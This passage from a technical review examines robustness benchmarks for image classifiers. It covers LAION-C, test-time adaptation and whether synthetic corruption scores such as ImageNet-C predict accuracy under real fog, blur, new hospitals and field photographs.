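The search results are convincing evidence of exposure. The difference in difficulty is weaker evidence, since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys more of the image. None of the three shows how much of a model's ImageNet-C score comes from exposure. Measuring that would require training a model on web images with the corrupted ones removed.

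### LAION-C and the comparison with people

The new test set, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be very rare even on the web, each at five levels:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the image with part of another photograph of similar colour.
- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the image as short, slanted coloured strokes.
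- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- *Geometric shapes* covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping figures.
- *Stickers* pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs, which hide 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest.

Li, Klein and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 photographs for each. Applying six distortions at five levels each produced 131,040 images. They set the levels so that, at the highest, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess.

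The comparison included 58 vision models, two multimodal chat models and 19 people. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
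| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

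EVA-G, a large pretrained vision transformer, beats the best person by 12 points overall, whereas in the studies before 2019 people easily beat networks on noisy images. EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person still beats it by 2 to 9 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models.

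The "best person" row combines the top scores from different groups of about six people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. With larger groups, the best human scores would probably be somewhat higher.

Models may also succeed in a different way from people. At the highest sticker level, almost none of the object is visible, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models recognise the class from the remaining background. Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Their agreement was at most about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is no more than chance and 1 means they got exactly the same images right and wrong.

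Most of the large models beat the ResNet-50 by a wide margin on LAION-C, which suggests that their robustness is partly general and that exposure alone doesn't explain their success on ImageNet-C. Web data isn't the only possible source of this robustness. A base-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%, while one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%. The LAION-pretrained model divides images into coarser patches, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

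LAION-C ranks models somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two tests was 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models changes order.

The new set will stay useful only while models don't train on it. Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 images with the six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. This shows that most of the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, and also how quickly exposure can inflate a score. (The paper's breakdown by level implies starting accuracies of 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers, which conflict with the 64.4% and 24.6% in its main results.)

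### Test-time adaptation

The simplest form of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the unlabelled test images, changes only the statistics in batch normalisation, a step that many networks apply after each layer. For each channel of values z, the step computes

$$y = a\,\frac{z-\mu}{s}+b$$

Here μ and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and a and b are learned weights. During ordinary testing, the network uses values of μ and s stored from training, which can be wrong for corrupted images.

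Suppose a channel has stored statistics μ = 0 and s = 1 from clean images, and gives 1 for a frog and −1 for a truck. Fog shrinks these values and shifts them upwards, to 0.9 for the frog and 0.1 for the truck. Normalizing with the stored statistics leaves both values positive, so later layers may classify both images as frogs. If the network instead computes the mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.4) of the foggy images, the formula restores the original 1 and −1.

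HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C*, a leaderboard compiled from papers, lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with an mCE of 62.2 on ImageNet-C after full re-estimation of these statistics, compared with the usual 76.7. Using only eight images at a time gives 65.0. The leaderboard credits both results to *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Full re-estimation lowers mCE by 14.5 points without retraining, as much as replacing the ResNet-50 with an ordinary ResNeXt-101 does.

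More complex methods also update the network's weights, for example by making its predictions more confident. The best of these in the same list brings a ResNet-50 to 50.5. The gains overlap with those from robust training. Re-estimation with eight images improves the ordinary network by 11.7 points but DeepAugment with AugMix by only 5.2, from 53.6 to 48.4.

These scores need a separate column because the model gets more information than an ordinary classifier. It receives a group of test images, usually with the same corruption at the same strength, and can measure what that corruption does. A phone that classifies one photograph at a time has no such group, and a stream that mixes fog, noise and clean images would give a less useful average. Many adaptation papers also test only at severity level 5. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* reports its adaptation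 results clearly, in a separate table labelled severity 5.

RobustBench has no such column. Croce and colleagues say that test-time adaptation breaks their rule against optimisation loops, and they mention a standard test for it as possible future work. Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics is a borderline case because it uses only averages, with no optimisation. But the prediction for one image depends on which other images are in the batch, so the score still isn't comparable with that of a fixed network.

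Adaptation can also worsen a model's confidence estimates, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Nam and colleagues adapted a model to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using a popular method that rewards confident predictions. By the end, the model had become overconfident, which tripled its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy).

A result with test-time adaptation is much easier to judge if the paper gives the batch size, the order of the corruptions, the severity levels and whether the model resets between corruptions. The paper should also give the same network's score without adaptation, since only that score belongs in a table of ordinary classifiers.

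## Whether synthetic corruption scores predict performance on real images

Corruption leaderboards score classifiers on existing photographs that software has distorted, but users care about how a classifier handles photographs taken in real fog, darkness or motion. Researchers have compared the two, and their conclusions about whether synthetic scores predict real performance depend heavily on which real change they tested.

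### The case for computed corruptions and the main objection

A tester who corrupts images by computer already has the correct labels and controls the strength of the corruption exactly. The clean and corrupted images show the same scene, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption and not from harder subjects. A short program can also make 10,000 foggy pictures, while photographing and labelling 10,000 objects in real fog would be a large project.

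The objection to synthetic corruptions is that cameras don't produce such images. The fog in CIFAR-10-C is a random cloud pattern over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. White noise is independent at every pixel, but camera software usually reduces noise, adjusts colours and compresses the picture, which changes the structure of the noise. Light JPEG compression removed most of the advantage of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector that copes with computed Gaussian blur may still fail under real motion blur. Bad weather also changes the scene itself, for instance when snow covers road markings.

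### Effective robustness on new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Seven of these were natural shifts, which use unmodified images that differ from the original test set. They included ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and video frames.

Like relative mCE, Taori and colleagues' main measure is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. They plotted accuracy on each new test set against clean accuracy for 78 models with ordinary training, and fitted a line after rescaling both axes. The line gives β(a), the accuracy expected on the new set from an ordinary model with clean accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above that line:

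$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

They also define relative robustness, τ, as the change in accuracy on the new set when a method is applied to a model. Suppose ordinary models with 76% clean accuracy score 63% on the new set, and those with 80% score 68%. A training method raises one model from 76% to 80% on clean images and from 63% to 69% on the new set. Its relative robustness is 6 points, but its effective robustness is only 1 point, because ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy already score 68% on the new set.

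A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. On one video test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Among ResNet-50s, however, adversarial training had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so users would have been better off with the ordinary network.

Models with high effective robustness on synthetic corruptions rarely had it on ImageNet-V2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness on adversarial attacks and on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped on natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images had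 −0.23 points.

These results are good evidence that a corruption score is not a general measure of robustness. They are much weaker evidence about performance under real noise or fog, because ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary new photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 also varied so little that any score had little to predict. Taori and colleagues say that their results are no reason to stop studying common corruptions.

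### Real blur, artworks and French shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues replied with a more direct test in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table compares the percentage error on these photographs with the average percentage error on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C. "Gain kept" is the improvement over the ordinary ResNet-50 on real blur, divided by the improvement on synthetic blur.

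| Network | Computed blur | Real blur | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | |
| With self-attention layers | 62 | 56.5 | 73% |
| With speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 60% |
| With stylised images | 61 | 56.7 | 50% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 59 | 54.8 | 65% |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 58 | 54.3 | 63% |
| With DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 45% |
| With AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 39% |
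| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 35% |
| With adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | |

(The paper's row for ResNet-152 looks inconsistent because its four separate blur figures are errors relative to AlexNet, while its average of 58 is a plain error.)

The networks rank almost the same on computed blur as on real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, but improvements on computed blur are a poor guide to the size of improvements on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix gains 20 points on computed blur but only 7 on real blur. The larger network and the pretrained one keep nearly two thirds of their gains on real blur, while AugMix keeps 39%, perhaps because it resembles computed motion blur more than real motion blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

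Other real changes gave different results. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and DeepAugment with AugMix cut error on these from 63.9% to 53.2%. The researchers also trained networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. An ordinary network had an error of 27.2% on similar photographs and 56.7% on shopfronts in France. AugMix lowered the error on the French shopfronts only to 55.4%. On photographs of clothing at unfamiliar sizes and angles, no method helped much beyond what its accuracy on familiar photographs would predict.

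Hendrycks and colleagues showed that gains on synthetic corruptions can carry over to real images, but they tested only one real corruption, so calling their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks is too strong. Their results are also consistent with the low correlation on ImageNet-V2. A method that makes networks less dependent on fine texture can help with blur and paintings, but there is little reason to expect it to help with French architecture.

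### When clean accuracy is enough

If clean accuracy already predicts accuracy on new images, a corruption score adds little. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this relation in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on another test set, where 1 is a perfect fit.

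| Test set | What changes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | New photographs, collected like the originals | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | New photographs, collected like the originals | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10 | Photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C fog | Computed fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C brightness | Computed brightness | 0.940 |
| Noise matched to CIFAR-10 | Noise that varies across pixels as the photographs do | 0.93 |
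| White noise | Independent noise at every pixel | 0.44 |

The lines are straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx k\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

If k is 0.5, a model with 84.1% clean accuracy scores 69.1% on the new set, and one with 97.7% scores 84.1%.

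Miller and colleagues prove that this relation holds in a simple case with two classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. It fails if the new data vary in different directions from the old. White noise has this effect because it is spread evenly over all spatial frequencies, while photographs consist mostly of low ones. Clean accuracy is then of little use for predicting how strongly the noise affects a network. Results for noise matched to CIFAR-10 support this explanation, because the line fits them nearly as well as it fits those for brightness.

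For these models, clean accuracy predicted fog accuracy on CIFAR-10-C well but white-noise accuracy poorly. Special training can still make a network's fog accuracy differ from what its clean accuracy would predict, as with Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network, which lost 18 points on fog.

Accuracy on the original images can also be a poor predictor of accuracy after a real change. Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% among models that all had 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

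### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The models in these three studies date from 2021 or earlier. Many current models train on huge web datasets that contain real fog and blur, as LAION-C showed, so the old correlations may not hold for them.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. They took models trained on clear street scenes and tested them on the 15 main corruptions at severity level 3 and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests.

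| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores on synthetic snow predicted performance on real snow well, even though the two look different to people. Scores on synthetic frost predicted performance on real fog better than scores on synthetic fog did. The low figure for night is unsurprising because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

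Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions, but their own result for fog is a good reason to doubt this. A correlation of 0.759 also leaves about 42% of the variation between models unexplained. Part of the agreement probably comes from better models doing better on everything, since the comparison doesn't correct for accuracy on clear scenes.

Two studies from August 2026 are also cautious about how well synthetic corruption scores predict real performance. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), on systems that work out a camera's path from its video, checks whether synthetic corruptions cause the same failures and the same ranking of methods as real ones, without assuming equal errors. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of training methods for vision transformers, the methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural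 shifts. This result is tentative because each method was trained with only one seed.

### Corruptions and photographs closer to a real camera

One way to answer the objection is to compute more realistic corruptions. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20, most of which use the distance to each part of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

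$$I = R\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

R is the clean pixel value, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, β sets the fog's density, and t is the share of light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.1 per metre and A = 0.9, a dark pixel of value 0.2 becomes 0.48 if the object is 5 metres away and 0.81 if it is 20 metres away, so the distant object almost vanishes.

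The simulated sensor noise combines shot noise with Gaussian noise of constant strength from the camera's electronics. Its standard deviation at pixel value x is √(x/c + σ²). With c = 100 and σ = 0.03, this is 0.036 on a dark pixel (x = 0.04) and 0.095 on a bright one (x = 0.81), whereas white noise would have the same strength on both. The simulated noise is closer to what a sensor records, but it is still added to a finished image, after the steps in which a real camera would have reduced it.

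Kar and colleagues compared their out-of-focus effect with the one in Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. A network's errors on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.80, higher than the correlation between its errors on ordinary defocus blur and on the After Effects images. This shows that a less demanding method can imitate a more demanding one, but both sets of images are computer-generated. On ImageNet, the new corruptions gave broadly similar results to ImageNet-C, except that adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much less than it did on ImageNet-C.

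*CrowdCC* instead adjusts its synthetic rain and snow to match real weather photographs on a few measures of appearance. It notes that this doesn't show whether models would rank the same way in real weather.

Another approach is to photograph pictures whose labels are known. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on and off, using many combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting 202,000 images have real sensor noise, underexposure and overexposure. Training with such photographs as well as the usual augmentations improved robustness on both this set and ImageNet-C.

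The tester still influences the result when using a real camera. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a similar benchmark with printed pictures and six lighting conditions, along with Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the classifier. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) rephotographed 20 of those pictures in four ways. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 model configurations.

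| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 |

A larger print alone raised accuracy by 32 points under automatic exposure. Lens led by almost 21 points on the published photographs but was slightly behind in all four new set-ups. The new tests used only 20 pictures and didn't match the original lighting, so they don't prove that Lens is useless, but they do show that a benchmark of real photographs needs to be described as carefully as a synthetic one.

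### Mango leaves and tissue slides

Researchers in applied fields often borrow the CIFAR and ImageNet method because they have few photographs of bad conditions. De Andrade and colleagues applied all 19 corruptions at five levels to 4,000 photographs of mango leaves, each healthy or with one of seven diseases. The table gives their results, with mCE relative to ResNet-101. LCNN is a small network designed for this task.

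| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Contrast | Fog | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 0.5 | 48.9 | 116 | 114 | 34 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6 | 63.4 | 66 | 64 | 80 |
| Xception | 2.1 | 94.5 | 130 | 147 | 76 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9 | 105.3 | 103 | 108 | 127 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LCNN was the most accurate network on clean images and the most robust by mCE. Relative mCE would put ResNet-101 first, mainly because its clean error is so high. But LCNN's average hides a serious weakness on foggy and low-contrast leaves, where it makes more mistakes than ResNet-101, so a grower who works in haze or flat light might prefer VGG-16.

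The corruptions were also not adapted to mangoes. The average includes snow and frost, although mangoes grow mainly in the tropics and subtropics, and no corruption simulates shadows from other leaves.

A bigger problem may be that the networks were tested on photographs they were trained on. The researchers corrupted all 4,000 photographs, including the 80% set aside for training. LCNN's clean error in this test is 0.5%, compared with about 3% on held-out photographs, which suggests this happened. If so, the scores partly measure how well each network recognises damaged copies of photographs it has already seen. The researchers acknowledge that they made no comparison with field photographs and ran no formal statistical tests.

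In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) chose corruptions that suit their field. They tested defocus, motion blur, pixelation, and changes in staining, colour saturation and brightness on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. Their score is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after a random corruption of limited strength.

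A ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but only 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy and did better under defocus (72.3%), but the two were almost level under motion blur and changes in saturation. The network with higher clean accuracy was clearly better under only some corruptions, though two networks are too few to establish a rule.

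Staining is a sensible choice because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, but a computed colour change can't replace slides from another hospital. The Camelyon17 results show that a classifier can do badly on another hospital's slides without losing any accuracy on familiar ones.

### Claims that need photographs from the place of use

The table sets out how far a CIFAR-10-C score supports some common claims.

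| Claim about a network | Support from a CIFAR-10-C score |
|---|---|
| It handles these computed corruptions better than another network | Direct, if the difference exceeds the variation between seeds |
| It will handle real blur better | Some, since rankings carried over on ImageNet, but the gain may be much smaller |
| It will handle real fog or darkness better | Weak |
| It will work in a new country or hospital | Almost none |
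| It will be right on a given percentage of images in use | None |

The last three claims need labelled photographs from where the system is used. The best starting point is a random sample of the pictures it receives, because this includes good and bad conditions in their true proportions. With 1,000 photographs and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points.

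Rare conditions need their own sample. If 2% of pictures are foggy, a random 1,000 will include only about 20 foggy ones, and an accuracy of 60% on those would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The tester can photograph extra foggy scenes, measure accuracy on them separately, and weight the result at 2% in the overall figure. Synthetic corruptions may be the only test available for conditions that haven't occurred yet, and they can at least show which kinds of damage to photograph first.
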